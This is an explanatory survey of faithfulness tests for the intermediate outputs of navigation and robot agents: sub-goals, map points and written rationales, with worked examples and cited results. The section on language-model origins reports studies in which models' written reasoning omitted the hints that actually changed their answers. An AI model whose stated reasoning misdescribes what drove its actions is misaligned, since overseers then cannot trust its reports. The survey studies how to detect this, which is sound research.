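# Faithfulness of intermediate outputs as explanations of navigation agents' actions

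## Navigation agents, their intermediate outputs, and what makes an explanation faithful

A navigation agent is a robot, vehicle or simulated body that has to reach a place and uses sensor data to choose each movement. Many of these agents produce a readable intermediate output between observation and movement, such as a nearer target on a map, a guess at which room lies behind a door, a question to a person, or a few sentences about the scene and the plan. People often treat this output as an explanation of the movement that follows. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the agent's components are connected and on how the agent responds when an experimenter changes the output.

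The research covers several tasks. In object-goal navigation, the agent must find an object of a named kind in an unfamiliar building and stop near it within a limited number of steps. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, give the example of a household robot fetching a towel in a home it has never been in.

Other agents follow route instructions. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this task, Room-to-Room, which has 21,567 instructions that paid workers wrote for paths through 90 scanned buildings. One instruction leads upstairs, past a piano and through an archway to moose antlers on a wall. The first agents moved between fixed camera positions. Newer ones mostly choose among four actions: forward, left, right and stop.

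The instruction may be incomplete at the start. *EvolveNav* (2025) allows it to be a dialogue, and some agents can ask a human guide questions along the way. A driving model receives camera frames and the car's recent motion and outputs a trajectory, a short list of points for the car to pass through. Driving differs from indoor navigation, but the most careful experiments on written reasoning are in driving.

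Agents for all these tasks come in two broad designs, a division that *VLingNav* (2026) also uses. A modular agent consists of parts with named jobs, such as a perception module that locates objects and a planning module that picks a path to them. Each part passes its output to the next, so an engineer can inspect what is passed. The other design is a single trained network. Developers take a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on expert demonstrations until it outputs movements. The result is a vision-language-action model. Liu and colleagues call this the dominant approach, but note that modular systems have transferred to real homes far better.

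A modular navigation agent needs intermediate outputs for its parts to work together. A single network writes them only if it was trained to, and that training does not guarantee that the agent's movements depend on what it writes.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that researchers had tended to conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its decision. If a developer attaches a text generator to a model and trains the generator on human-written explanations, its sentences will resemble human reasons, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation,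 and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

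Jacovi and Goldberg also do not accept that a model can be "inherently interpretable" by design. They treat that as a claim to check with the same tests as any other. This applies to modular navigators, where the readable outputs that modules pass to each other look like explanations by construction. They also think complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the computation and so must differ from it somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, and on which inputs.

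### Where the output sits in the computation

Let $o$ stand for the observation (images, instruction, memory of earlier steps), $z$ for the intermediate output and $a$ for the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write an agent that reasons before acting as

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z \mid o)\; p(a \mid z, o)$$

The agent first produces $z$ from the observation $o$, then produces $a$ from both $z$ and $o$. The equation holds for any pair of outputs, even when $z$ has no influence on $a$. For $z$ to influence $a$, the second factor must vary with $z$ when $o$ is fixed, and whether it does depends on which of four positions $z$ occupies.

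In a **bottleneck**, the action can depend on the observation only through $z$, so $p(a \mid z, o)$ reduces to $p(a \mid z)$. A simple example is a planner that follows fixed rules and receives only a target point from perception. If an experimenter overwrites the target, the robot has to head for the new one, because the planner receives no image of the old one. The target then explains where the robot is going, but not why perception picked that target. A bottleneck also need not be readable. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called DualVLN that compresses its past observations into a numerical code before a separate component generates the movement. A person cannot interpret that code by looking at it.

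**$z$ is one input among several.** The component that chooses the action also receives the observation directly, which creates a bypass around $z$. In *AdaNav* (2025), for example, the navigation policy takes the history, the instruction and the reasoning text written so far. Overwriting $z$ could redirect such an agent completely, partly or not at all, and which of these happens cannot be determined from the architecture alone. If the observation alone determines the action, the text is a rationalisation of a decision the agent would have made anyway. Foutter and colleagues also define a stricter chain condition that rules out any bypass, and train a critic called Pinocchio to reward consistent reasoning.

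*StopWatch* measures how intermediate text affects an indoor agent's success. One model writes a short text for each image, listing the kinds of object in view and the distance to the goal. A second model uses the text and images to choose the movement. When Liu and colleagues replaced the predicted text with true text, success in finding unfamiliar kinds of object rose from 69.6% to 91.6%. Of that 22-point gain, 9 points came from correcting only the distance in cases where the text already listed the goal correctly, and 13 came from correcting the object list. The text clearly influences the agent's actions, but every replacement agreed with the scene, so the experiment does not show what the agent would do if the text contradicted a clear view of the goal.

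The intermediate output $z$ is a **side output** when the same internal state yields both $z$ and the action $a$, and $z$ plays no part in choosing $a$. Overwriting $z$ should then leave $a$ unchanged. The driving model OmniDrive is an example. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planner does not receive the reasoning text. *EvolveNav* comes close to this. It computes the action from a special marker placed before the reasoning text, and in a model that writes from left to right, later words cannot affect an earlier position. A side output can still have value, because training on the text may have shaped the shared internal state, and the text may describe that state well.

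**Message to another party.** When an agent asks a human guide a question, the question affects the agent's later actions through the guide's reply, which becomes part of the next observation. An experimenter who overwrites the question therefore has to decide what happens to the reply. If the guide answers the altered question, the agent's later movements should change along with the answer. If the experimenter keeps the original reply, the movements should stay the same, unless the agent also stores its own question as an input. The question can explain how the agent got a piece of information, but not why it asked.

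### The tests

The easiest test is to record $z$ and $a$ over many runs, without changing anything, and count how often they match, for instance how often the agent turns left when the text announces a left turn. Frequent mismatches show that the output misdescribes the action, but frequent matches are much weaker evidence because the observation may have produced both. Foutter and colleagues prove a version of this point for their own definition of faithfulness. They show that a faithful policy must produce consistent reasoning, but that a policy can produce perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its action without using the text.

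To test whether $z$ affects the agent's action, the experimenter has to intervene by overwriting $z$ while holding everything else fixed. The procedure below includes the controls that Manalu and colleagues use.

1. Run the agent on a scene and save its output and its action.
2. Insert the saved output back into the agent through the editing software, with the same random seed and settings. The action should not change. If it does, the act of inserting text disturbs the agent.
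3. Insert a paraphrase, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. Record how far the action moves.
4. Insert an edit that calls for a different action. Record how far the action moves.
5. Subtract the movement in step 3 from the movement in step 4.

The result of the subtraction is the content effect. If $D$ measures the difference between two actions, and $a_{\text{self}}$ is the action that follows the agent's own unedited output, then

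$$\text{content effect} = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

For a driving trajectory, $D$ can be the average distance in metres between corresponding points. For a choice between left and right, $D$ can be 0 when the actions match and 1 when they differ, so its average over many scenes is the share of changed actions. The subtraction matters because a network may react to any unfamiliar wording. Without it, a model that is sensitive only to wording would look like one that acts on meaning.

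Different edits to an agent's text remove different information. The table shows this for a sentence an indoor agent might write, "The kitchen is on the left, so turn left." It adapts the edits of Manalu and colleagues and adds a shuffled version.

| Edit | Text that the agent receives | What a change in action points to |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Turn left, because the kitchen lies on that side." | Sensitivity to wording |
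| Altered decision | "The kitchen is on the right, so turn right." | Use of the meaning |
| Negation | "The kitchen is not on the left, so do not turn left." | Use of the meaning, in a fixed form |
| Swap | "The stairs are ahead, so go straight on." (from another scene) | Use of the meaning, in words the agent itself might write |
| Shuffled words | "left so the turn kitchen on is left the" | Need for an orderly sentence |
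| Filler | A row of dots of the same length | Need for meaningful text of some kind |
| Deletion | Nothing | Need for the text to be there |

Deletion is the easiest of these to misread. An agent that always had text in a given slot during training may go off course when that slot is empty, whatever the missing text said, so the failure does not show that the agent was acting on the text's content. Filler and shuffled text help to distinguish a reaction to the empty slot from dependence on the content. Comparing separately trained agents, with and without text, does not answer the question either. Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons in earlier driving research show how training on reasoning affects performance, not whether a finished model's action depends on what its text means.

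Overwriting an agent's text with a false sentence creates a conflict with the images. An agent that weighs several sources might sensibly discount that sentence, so a small effect does not prove that the text never matters. The position of the edit also matters. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed an early reasoning step in a language-model agent and let it write the remaining steps afresh. The agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original answer. With only 30 audited traces, this is thin evidence about how common the behaviour is, but it shows why editing the final decision tests something different from editing an early step. A large content effect establishes only that the meaning of the text influences the action. Testing whether the agent takes the action the new text indicates requires a separate count.

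The remaining test changes the scene instead of the output. Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera frames an object that the model's reasoning had named as relevant, then had the model generate new reasoning and a new trajectory. They chose an editing tool that also removed the object's shadows and reflections, which might otherwise have revealed it. If the reasoning still mentions an erased pedestrian, it is not grounded in the images. If reasoning and trajectory both change, the result is harder to interpret, because the edited images could have changed each of them separately. Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras entirely and expressed the effect of every text edit as a share of the model's response to the blanked cameras.

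### Two agents at a hallway junction

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests can give conflicting results. Two agents are looking for a refrigerator and reach a junction with doorways on the left and right. Each agent labels the room on the left "kitchen" or "bedroom", and then turns. A left turn matches "kitchen" and a right turn matches "bedroom". Agent A chooses its turn based on the label. In Agent B, the component that chooses the turn also receives the label, but it learned in training to rely on the images and ignore the label.

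| Test (all figures invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn matches the label | 95% | 95% |
| Turn changes when the agent's own label goes back in | 0% | 0% |
| Turn changes when the label is a paraphrase ("room for cooking") | 4% | 3% |
| Turn changes when "bedroom" replaces "kitchen" | 88% | 3% |
| Content effect | 84 points | 0 points |
| Turn changes when the two rooms trade places | 93% | 93% |
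| Turn changes when the label is missing | 45% | 40% |

To an observer, the two agents' labels look like equally good explanations. Both agents' labels agree with their turns, and when the building is rearranged, both agents notice the new layout and update the label and turn together. Deleting the label makes agent B appear to depend on it, although B ignores its content. Only overwriting the label shows that agent A acts on the content and agent B does not. An operator who corrects a wrong label will therefore redirect agent A, but will only make the display more accurate for agent B.

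*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,252 forks similar to this junction from indoor routes. At each fork, it keeps the agent's position and history fixed and changes the rest of the instruction to call for the other branch. Because this changes an input rather than an intermediate output, it tests whether an agent follows instructions, not whether its explanations are faithful. Still, the results are a reason not to infer why an agent acts from how well it performs. Of the four models tested, Uni-NaVid had the highest reported success rate on the underlying benchmark, 56.1%, yet it produced the same short sequence of actions under both instructions at 86% of the forks. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4%, did so at 32%.

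### Origins in research on language models

These tests come from work on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put examples in the prompt that nudged the model towards a particular answer. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answers followed the nudge, but its written reasoning gave a different explanation and left out the nudge. In the notation above, Turpin and colleagues changed $o$ and checked whether the change appeared in $z$.

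Lanham and colleagues intervened on $z$ itself. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, paraphrased it, or replaced it with dots. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely. Cutting it short changed more than 60% of answers to algebra word problems, but under 10% on three sets of science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the model benefits only from extra computing time. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without the text. Manalu and colleagues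 later used paraphrases as the baseline to subtract.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe the model's real process, and that each test rules out only one kind of unfaithfulness. The tests remain in use, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four to compare reasoning across languages.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, followed the approach of Turpin and colleagues by adding hints to exam questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgment rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Such rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying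 the same responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

When these methods are applied to navigation, researchers must decide how large a change counts as an effect, because a path can shift by ten centimetres, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or does not. Many experiments score single decisions on recorded routes, where a changed action does not affect what the agent observes next. In a closed loop it does, so a small deviation can grow or the agent can recover from it. Makowski and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two indoor route-following agents, AwareVLN and NaVILA, by blurring the images in the agents' memory. On recorded routes, blurring affected AwareVLN's decisions less than NaVILA's. In the closed loop, with 90% of the images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell more, from 58% to 16%, while NaVILA's fell from 50% to 14%.

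## Sub-goals on a map: the SemExp object-finding agent and its successors

SemExp, an object-finding agent from 2020, won that year's Habitat ObjectNav Challenge, a competition in simulated homes. It found its target in 25.3% of searches, compared with 18.8% for the runner-up. Later agents have outperformed it, but many still divide the work as SemExp did, with one component picking a point on a map and another walking to it. The point is a readable sub-goal, and in SemExp it determines where the agent goes.

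Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*, describe four steps between the camera image and the movement.

1. An image-recognition network called Mask R-CNN marks which pixels belong to which kind of object, a task known as segmentation. A depth camera supplies the distance to each pixel, so the agent can place the labelled pixels in space and flatten them into a top-down grid with cells 5 cm wide. The grid has a layer for obstacles, a layer for explored area and a layer for each of 15 kinds of object.
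2. A goal policy picks a point on the grid, the long-term goal. If the target's layer already has marked cells, those cells become the goal. Otherwise a neural network receives the map, the agent's present and past positions and the kind of object to find, and outputs a point. It picks a new one every 25 steps.
3. A path planner, the Fast Marching Method, computes a path to the goal from the obstacle layer. It replans at every step as the map fills in.
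4. The agent makes the next move along that path.

SemExp found its target in 54.4% of searches in scans of real homes from the Gibson collection. A single network that Chaplot and colleagues trained end to end, with the same kind of object labels as extra input, found its target in 15.9%.

Let $g$ be the long-term goal, $x$ the agent's position and heading, and $m_{\text{obstacle}}$ the obstacle layer. Steps 3 and 4 then amount to

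$$a = f(x,\; m_{\text{obstacle}},\; g)$$

The camera image does not appear on the right-hand side, and $f$ is a fixed procedure with no learned parts and no randomness. Moving $g$ therefore redirects the agent if the obstacle layer shows a way through. Anyone can check this by rerunning the planner on a saved map with a different goal. The sub-goal explains the agent's heading, but a detour around a table comes from the obstacle layer.

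### The reason for choosing the point

An observer can trace the agent's actions further back once the target is on the map. The goal policy then follows a hand-written rule, so the observer can say that the agent is crossing the room because Mask R-CNN labelled some pixels there "bed". That explanation is faithful even if the label is wrong and the object is a sofa.

During the search, the chosen point shows where the agent is heading but not why the network chose it. The agent may be heading for a doorway because a couch stands near it and televisions are often near couches. The shape of the room, the amount of unexplored space, or the places the agent had already visited may also have mattered. All of these are inputs to the network, and any of them could have led to the same point. Chaplot and colleagues trained the network by rewarding it for reducing the distance to the nearest target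 object. This explains how the network learned to make useful choices in general, but not which inputs led to a particular choice.

The SemExp paper offers evidence that the policy learned which objects tend to be near each other. On a real robot, SemExp succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and in a search for a potted plant, its long-term goals often fell where one might expect a plant. The paper concludes that the policy was exploiting the structure of the map, but this conclusion relies on a person judging these goals to be plausible.

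Their simulated comparisons are more informative. Success fell from 54.4% to 45.0% when they replaced the goal policy with one trained only to explore as much area as possible. It was 48.8% when they kept a goal-directed policy but removed the object layers from its map, leaving the obstacles. About 40% of the goal policy's advantage therefore remained without object labels, and Chaplot and colleagues infer that a policy can learn something about where objects are from the obstacle map alone. An observer who sees SemExp head for a spot beside a couch should therefore be less confident that the couch explains the choice. But these agents were trained separately, so the comparison does not show what the full agent relied on. A more direct test would swap the couch and toilet layers of a saved map, keep the obstacles fixed, and record whether the long-term goal moves.

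StructNav, a later agent with a similar layout, avoids the problem by replacing the learned policy with a formula. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How To Not Train Your Dragon*, let the agent choose among frontiers, which are the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. For the first 50 steps it prefers frontiers that are long and close. After that it scores each frontier $i$ by the objects around it:

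$$u_i = \frac{1}{k\,d_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{D_j\sqrt{V_j}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the walking distance to the frontier, $k$ is the number of objects considered, $D_j$ is the typical distance between objects of kind $j$ and the target kind, and $V_j$ is the variance of that distance. In a search for a toilet, a sink near a frontier raises the frontier's score because sinks and toilets are reliably close together. Anyone can compute the sink's contribution, so in StructNav, as in other planners with a known choice rule, the explanation covers the choice of sub-goal as well as the movement.

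A reader could not have learned these reasons from success rates. StructNav found the target in 69.3% of searches whether its distances came from a language model's word representations or from measurements in training homes. With no object information in the formula, it still found the target in 62.3%.

### Replacing a module's output with the truth

In a modular agent, developers can replace one part's prediction with the correct value from the simulator and count the additional successes. Chaplot and colleagues did this with SemExp's segmentation. Chen and colleagues did it with StructNav, first correcting the agent's estimate of its own position, then the segmentation, then the scene graph, which records the detected objects and their relative positions. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of analysis on SemExp in 1,093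 simulated searches and also gave the agent more time.

| Agent | Condition | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| SemExp (Chaplot and colleagues) | Own segmentation | 54.4% |
| | True segmentation | 73.1% |
| StructNav (Chen and colleagues) | Own predictions throughout | 57.6% |
| | True position | 69.3% |
| | True position and segmentation | 84.2% |
| | True position, segmentation and scene graph | 84.9% |
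| SemExp (Gervet and colleagues) | Own segmentation, 500 steps | 733 of 1,093 (67%) |
| | True segmentation, 500 steps | 843 of 1,093 (77%) |
| | True segmentation, 2,000 steps | 876 of 1,093 (80%) |

All three analyses identify segmentation as a major cause of failure. In StructNav's rows, though, the gain from correcting each stage depends on the order in which the stages were corrected. A true scene graph added only 0.7 points, but by then the agent was already building its own graph from true labels, so there was little left to correct.

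Gervet and colleagues examined the 217 searches that still failed. In 157 of them, the agent had reached an object of the right kind that the dataset's annotators had failed to label. In the other 60, it got stuck in a narrow passage, sometimes with a good sub-goal on the far side. Counting the 157 as successes raised the agent's original success rate to 81.4%. They attributed the remaining failures to segmentation errors (10.1% of searches), narrow passages (5.5%) and poor exploration (3.0%).

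In simulation, these results explain failures well enough for an engineer to know what to repair, but they carry over poorly to real homes. On a robot in six homes, SemExp succeeded in 90% of 60 searches. Depth camera errors caused five of the six failures, for instance when noise closed off a doorway on the map, and segmentation caused none.

The swaps reveal much less about the agent's reasons. The agent uses segmentation both to choose where to search and to recognise the target. An extra success may mean that it recognised a bed it had previously walked past, ignored a false one, or searched a better room. The exploration sub-goal improved only in the last case, and the totals do not separate the three. The 110 extra successes are also a net figure, so true labels may have turned some successful searches into failures. The poor exploration category consists of 33 extra successes when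 the agent had 2,000 steps instead of 500. The policy's sub-goals evidently led to those targets too slowly, but it is still unknown why the policy sent the agent elsewhere first. To study the agent's reasons with the same setup, an experimenter would have to record how the sub-goal moved after each correction, as well as whether the search succeeded.

True values are also limited, like the corrected text in *StopWatch*, because they always agree with the scene. Chen and colleagues fed StructNav false values as well. Starting from true segmentation, they gave each object a wrong label with a set probability, or removed its label.

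| Labels given to StructNav | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| All true | 84.2% |
| 10% replaced with another kind of object | 62.0% |
| 30% replaced | 43.9% |
| 50% replaced | 35.1% |
| 50% removed | 84.7% |

Removing half the labels did not hurt performance, but falsifying a tenth of them lowered it by 22 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the first result to repetition across frames. If each frame loses a label with probability one half, an object goes unlabelled in five consecutive frames only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5 \approx 0.031$). A false label can do damage in a single frame because StructNav heads straight for anything labelled as the target. The contrast is good evidence that the agent acts on what the labels mean. It also shows that deleting an output can understate its influence, whereas the usual worry with written reasoning is that deletion overstates it.

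### Sub-goals drawn at random

*MOPA* (Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of choosing where to explore. The agent had to find three objects in a fixed order within 2,500 steps, and it received true object labels so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison. In one method, the agent picked a random point on the top-down map, walked towards it for up to 50 steps and then picked another. It found all three objects in 81% of searches this way, compared with 76% using a learned policy trained to cover ground. Heading for the nearest frontier succeeded in 72% of searches, as did Stubborn, a method that heads for a corner of the area around the agent.

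Raychaudhuri and colleagues suggest several reasons. An agent that follows frontiers tends to finish one direction before trying another, and may run out of time if the target is behind it. Random points often send an agent in new directions. Most of the homes were also small, under 100 square metres, and the agent could spot an object from across a room.

The task also favoured random sub-goals because the experimenters had placed the objects at random, so knowledge of homes could not help. They also tested ordinary object-goal navigation, where objects are in their usual places, such as a toilet in a bathroom. With true labels, the random method succeeded in 64% of searches and SemExp's goal policy in 62%. But the random method used a learned walker, while SemExp's policy used the Fast Marching planner. In the three-object task, replacing that planner with the learned walker had by itself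 raised success from 18% to 81%, so the near tie does not establish that random sub-goals are as good as SemExp's. Gervet and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the planner and changing only the rule for choosing sub-goals. SemExp's learned policy beat the nearest-frontier rule by 81% to 78% in simulation and by 90% to 80% in real homes.

If the random method draws a point beyond a kitchen door, the agent may walk through and find a refrigerator. The sub-goal would faithfully explain why the agent went through the door, as it would in SemExp. An onlooker would probably add that the agent expected to find a refrigerator in the kitchen, but this would be false, because the choice did not depend on anything about kitchens or refrigerators. A sub-goal can therefore completely explain the agent's heading even if the sub-goal itself was chosen at random.

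The 81% success rate shows how much of an agent's search efficiency can arise without any sensible reasons behind its choice of sub-goals. This weakens the common inference that a learned policy has such reasons if the agent searches efficiently and its sub-goals look sensible.

### Language models that choose the sub-goal

Many recent agents choose sub-goals using a vision-language model that was never trained on the task. *OpenFrontier* (2026) detects frontiers in the camera image and uses such a model to estimate how likely each one is to lead to the target. It describes the frontiers as "interpretable" anchors, which is accurate for their locations, since a person can see where they are. The scores are not interpretable, because their basis is inside the model, just as the basis for SemExp's choices was inside its goal policy.

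*RTNav* (2026) uses a prompt that numbers the candidate directions and requires the model to return one number and no other text. The prompt also lists criteria, such as preferring directions related to the target and avoiding closed doors and dead ends. An operator can read these instructions, but they don't show how the model chose a direction.

In *Efficient Navigation in Unknown Indoor Environments with Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model assigns each candidate sub-goal a probability and adds a short rationale "for interpretability". The system samples several such answers and takes the median probability for each candidate, and a conventional trajectory planner controls the movement. Each rationale therefore belongs to a single sample, while the decision combines all of them. The samples seldom disagreed about the ranking, but samples that rank the candidates identically can still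 give different reasons, and taking the median does not select between those reasons.

The rationale is further from the decision in CSG-Nav, an agent that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CSG-Nav*, tested in simulation and on real robots. At each step a language model reads descriptions of six directions, scores each from 0 to 10 for relevance to the target, and writes a rationale for the score. Only the score goes any further. The agent spreads it over the accessible cells in that direction and merges it with earlier scores. For one such cell the update is

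$$V_{\text{new}} = \frac{C\,V_{\text{old}} + w\,S}{C + w}$$

where $S$ is the new score, $V_{\text{old}}$ is the cell's existing value, $C$ is the confidence in that value and $w$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the agent. The agent then averages the values in each direction and takes the highest.

In an invented example, the model scores a direction 9 and writes that a kitchen counter is visible there. For a distant cell with $w = 0.2$, $C = 0.8$ and an old value of 3, the new value is $(0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 9)/1.0 = 4.2$. If most cells in that direction are similar, the agent instead chooses a direction with a steady value of 5, away from the counter in its latest rationale. The formula fully explains this choice, but the rationale does not mention distance or earlier scores.

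The rationale also may not explain the score. A rationale written after the score cannot have influenced it. If the rationale came first, an experimenter would have to measure how much its content affects the score.

### Where a bypass opens

A system with a language model at the top can still route every action through the sub-goal. In *Goal2Pixel* (2026), the model writes the coordinates of a pixel in the current image. The system uses the depth at that pixel to convert it to a point in space, then passes the point to a small planner of the kind SemExp used. Pixels in certain reserved regions mean turn left, turn right or stop. The model controls the robot only through these coordinates, so editing them redirects the robot.

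Sensor information can bypass the sub-goal when the component that moves the agent is a learned network with its own sensor input, even if the sub-goal itself doesn't change. *Image-Goal Navigation in Complex Environments via Modular Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that looks for the place where a given photograph was taken and picks long-term goals on a map much as SemExp does. In simulation, the Fast Marching planner moved the agent to those goals, which made each goal a bottleneck. On the real robot, a learned planner replaced it and also read the sensors directly to steer around people and clutter, so the goal was only one of several inputs.

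MOPA's learned walker is a milder case. It receives the sub-goal's relative position together with depth images and a memory of earlier steps. It usually heads for the sub-goal because it was trained to walk to given points, but no fixed rule guarantees this. In one analysis, 11% of searches failed because the agent had seen the target but never stopped beside it, which Raychaudhuri and colleagues attribute to the walker. The fixed planners in the MOPA experiments could also produce steps that the sub-goal does not explain. When they got trapped in corners, an escape routine alternated turns and forward steps until the agent was free.

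In DualVLN, the route-following agent that compresses its past observations into a numerical code, the readable sub-goal is less directly connected to the robot's movement. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025) describes a slow planner that names a pixel as the next waypoint and a fast policy that generates the trajectory from live camera images and numerical features taken from inside the planner. *VLNVerse* (2025) describes a similar pair, with the planner running at 2 cycles a second and the policy at 30. Its developers first train the two parts separately with explicit pixel or point goals, then tune them together and replace the pixel with a "latent plan" of learned tokens. They say they do this to avoid geometric ambiguity. As a result, an operator may be looking at a pixel that the fast policy never receives. Editing that pixel would redirect the robot only if the planner computed its features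 after the edit and the fast policy then followed those features in preference to its own camera images.

Sub-goals in words make a bypass almost unavoidable. A Fast Marching planner can plan a path to a point on a map, but it can't act on "pick up the T-shirt". Some component has to find the T-shirt in the image, so it must receive the image along with the words. *Think before Go* (2026) divides navigation this way, with a vision-language model that infers a short-term objective and a policy trained by reinforcement learning that chooses the movements. The more detailed evidence comes from robots that handle objects. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) splits such a system into the same two factors as Foutter and colleagues. An upper model issues a sub-task in words, and a lower policy chooses the action from that sub-task and the current observation,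 so the bypass is part of the design.

How much a sub-task's words matter depends on what the image already shows. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the same lower policy on four long household tasks, giving it either the whole task as its command or a sequence of sub-tasks from an upper model. With sub-tasks, it succeeded in 18 of 40 trials, up from 11. The largest gain was in cooking tomato and eggs, from 0 to 4 successes in 10. Added salt is barely visible, so policies working from the whole task tended to salt the dish repeatedly or not at all. The upper model keeps a record of completed steps, so its sub-task supplies information missing from the current image. In making milk tea, both versions succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. With ten trials per task, these differences are rough, but the salt example gives a reason to think that the sub-task influenced the action.

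Cai and colleagues also set up matched scenes on a make-up table and changed only the command. LingBot-VLA, one of the models they tested, tended to take a nearby object instead of the one named, and put away the eyelash curler in 3 of 10 trials. Their own policy succeeded in 9. The command was a full instruction, not a sub-task from an upper model, but it went into the same input. If a model like LingBot-VLA took sub-tasks from a planner, the planner's display could read "pick up the eyelash curler" while the arm reached for a different object nearby.

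Further training can also make the same lower policy less responsive to its commands. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0.5 on a single instruction and put it back under the same kind of planner. Success on three simulated tasks fell from 73.3% to 32.0%, and they report that the model had overfitted to that instruction and responded less to others. Success measures responsiveness only indirectly, since a fine-tuned model may also lose some of its skill at handling objects. The system's diagram stayed the same after fine-tuning, with the sub-task still an input to the lower policy.

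## Sub-goal estimates inside a known planning rule

SemExp's goal policy outputs a point without a reason for choosing it. StructNav's formula provides a reason, but it can use only the quantities its developers wrote into it. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) combines a learned network with a fixed equation. The network estimates from camera images what lies beyond each frontier, and the equation turns these estimates into a choice. When a person asks why the robot did not go another way, the system computes how the estimates would have to change for the robot to go that way.

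In learning over subgoals planning, a robot knows the coordinates of its goal but cannot see it, and its map covers only part of the building. The robot chooses among frontiers, the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space, then travels to the one it chose and explores the space beyond. *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments* (Stein, Bradley and Roy, 2018) introduced this approach. In simulations of real floor plans, it lowered expected travel cost by 21% compared with planning as if all unseen space were empty.

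### From estimates to a choice

The network outputs three estimates for each frontier: a chance of success, a cost of success and a cost of failure. The equation combines them with distances from the map:

$$Q(b,a) = D(b,a) + P_S(a)\,R_S(a) + \bigl(1-P_S(a)\bigr)\Bigl[R_E(a) + \min_{a'} Q(b',a')\Bigr]$$

- $a$ is the action of exploring beyond one frontier, and $b$ is what the robot currently has to go on: its map, its position and its estimates.
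- $Q(b,a)$ is the expected distance to the goal if the robot tries $a$ first.
- $D(b,a)$ is the distance to the frontier through known space.
- $P_S(a)$ is the estimated chance that a route to the goal leads through the frontier.
- $R_S(a)$ is the estimated distance from the frontier to the goal if there is such a route.
- $R_E(a)$ is the estimated distance the robot covers in exploring and turning back if there is none.
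- $b'$ is the situation after a failure, with the robot at the failed frontier and that frontier crossed off. The minimum runs over the remaining frontiers $a'$.

This is a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the cost of an action as its immediate cost plus the expected cost of what follows. The robot heads for the frontier with the lowest $Q$ and recalculates as its map grows.

Suppose a robot can enter a classroom or follow a hallway, and the two entrances are 10 m apart. All the numbers are invented.

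| | Classroom | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the robot, $D$ | 5 m | 10 m |
| Chance of success, $P_S$ | 80% | 90% |
| Cost of success, $R_S$ | 20 m | 30 m |
| Cost of failure, $R_E$ | 10 m | 45 m |

If the robot fails in the classroom, it still has to try the hallway, at an expected cost of $10 + 0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 45 = 41.5$ m. If it fails in the hallway first, the classroom costs $10 + 0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10 = 28$ m. For simplicity, the example adds no further cost if both fail. The two options then compare as follows:

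$$Q(\text{classroom}) = 5 + 0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times (10 + 41.5) = 31.3 \text{ m}$$

$$Q(\text{hallway}) = 10 + 0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times (45 + 28) = 44.3 \text{ m}$$

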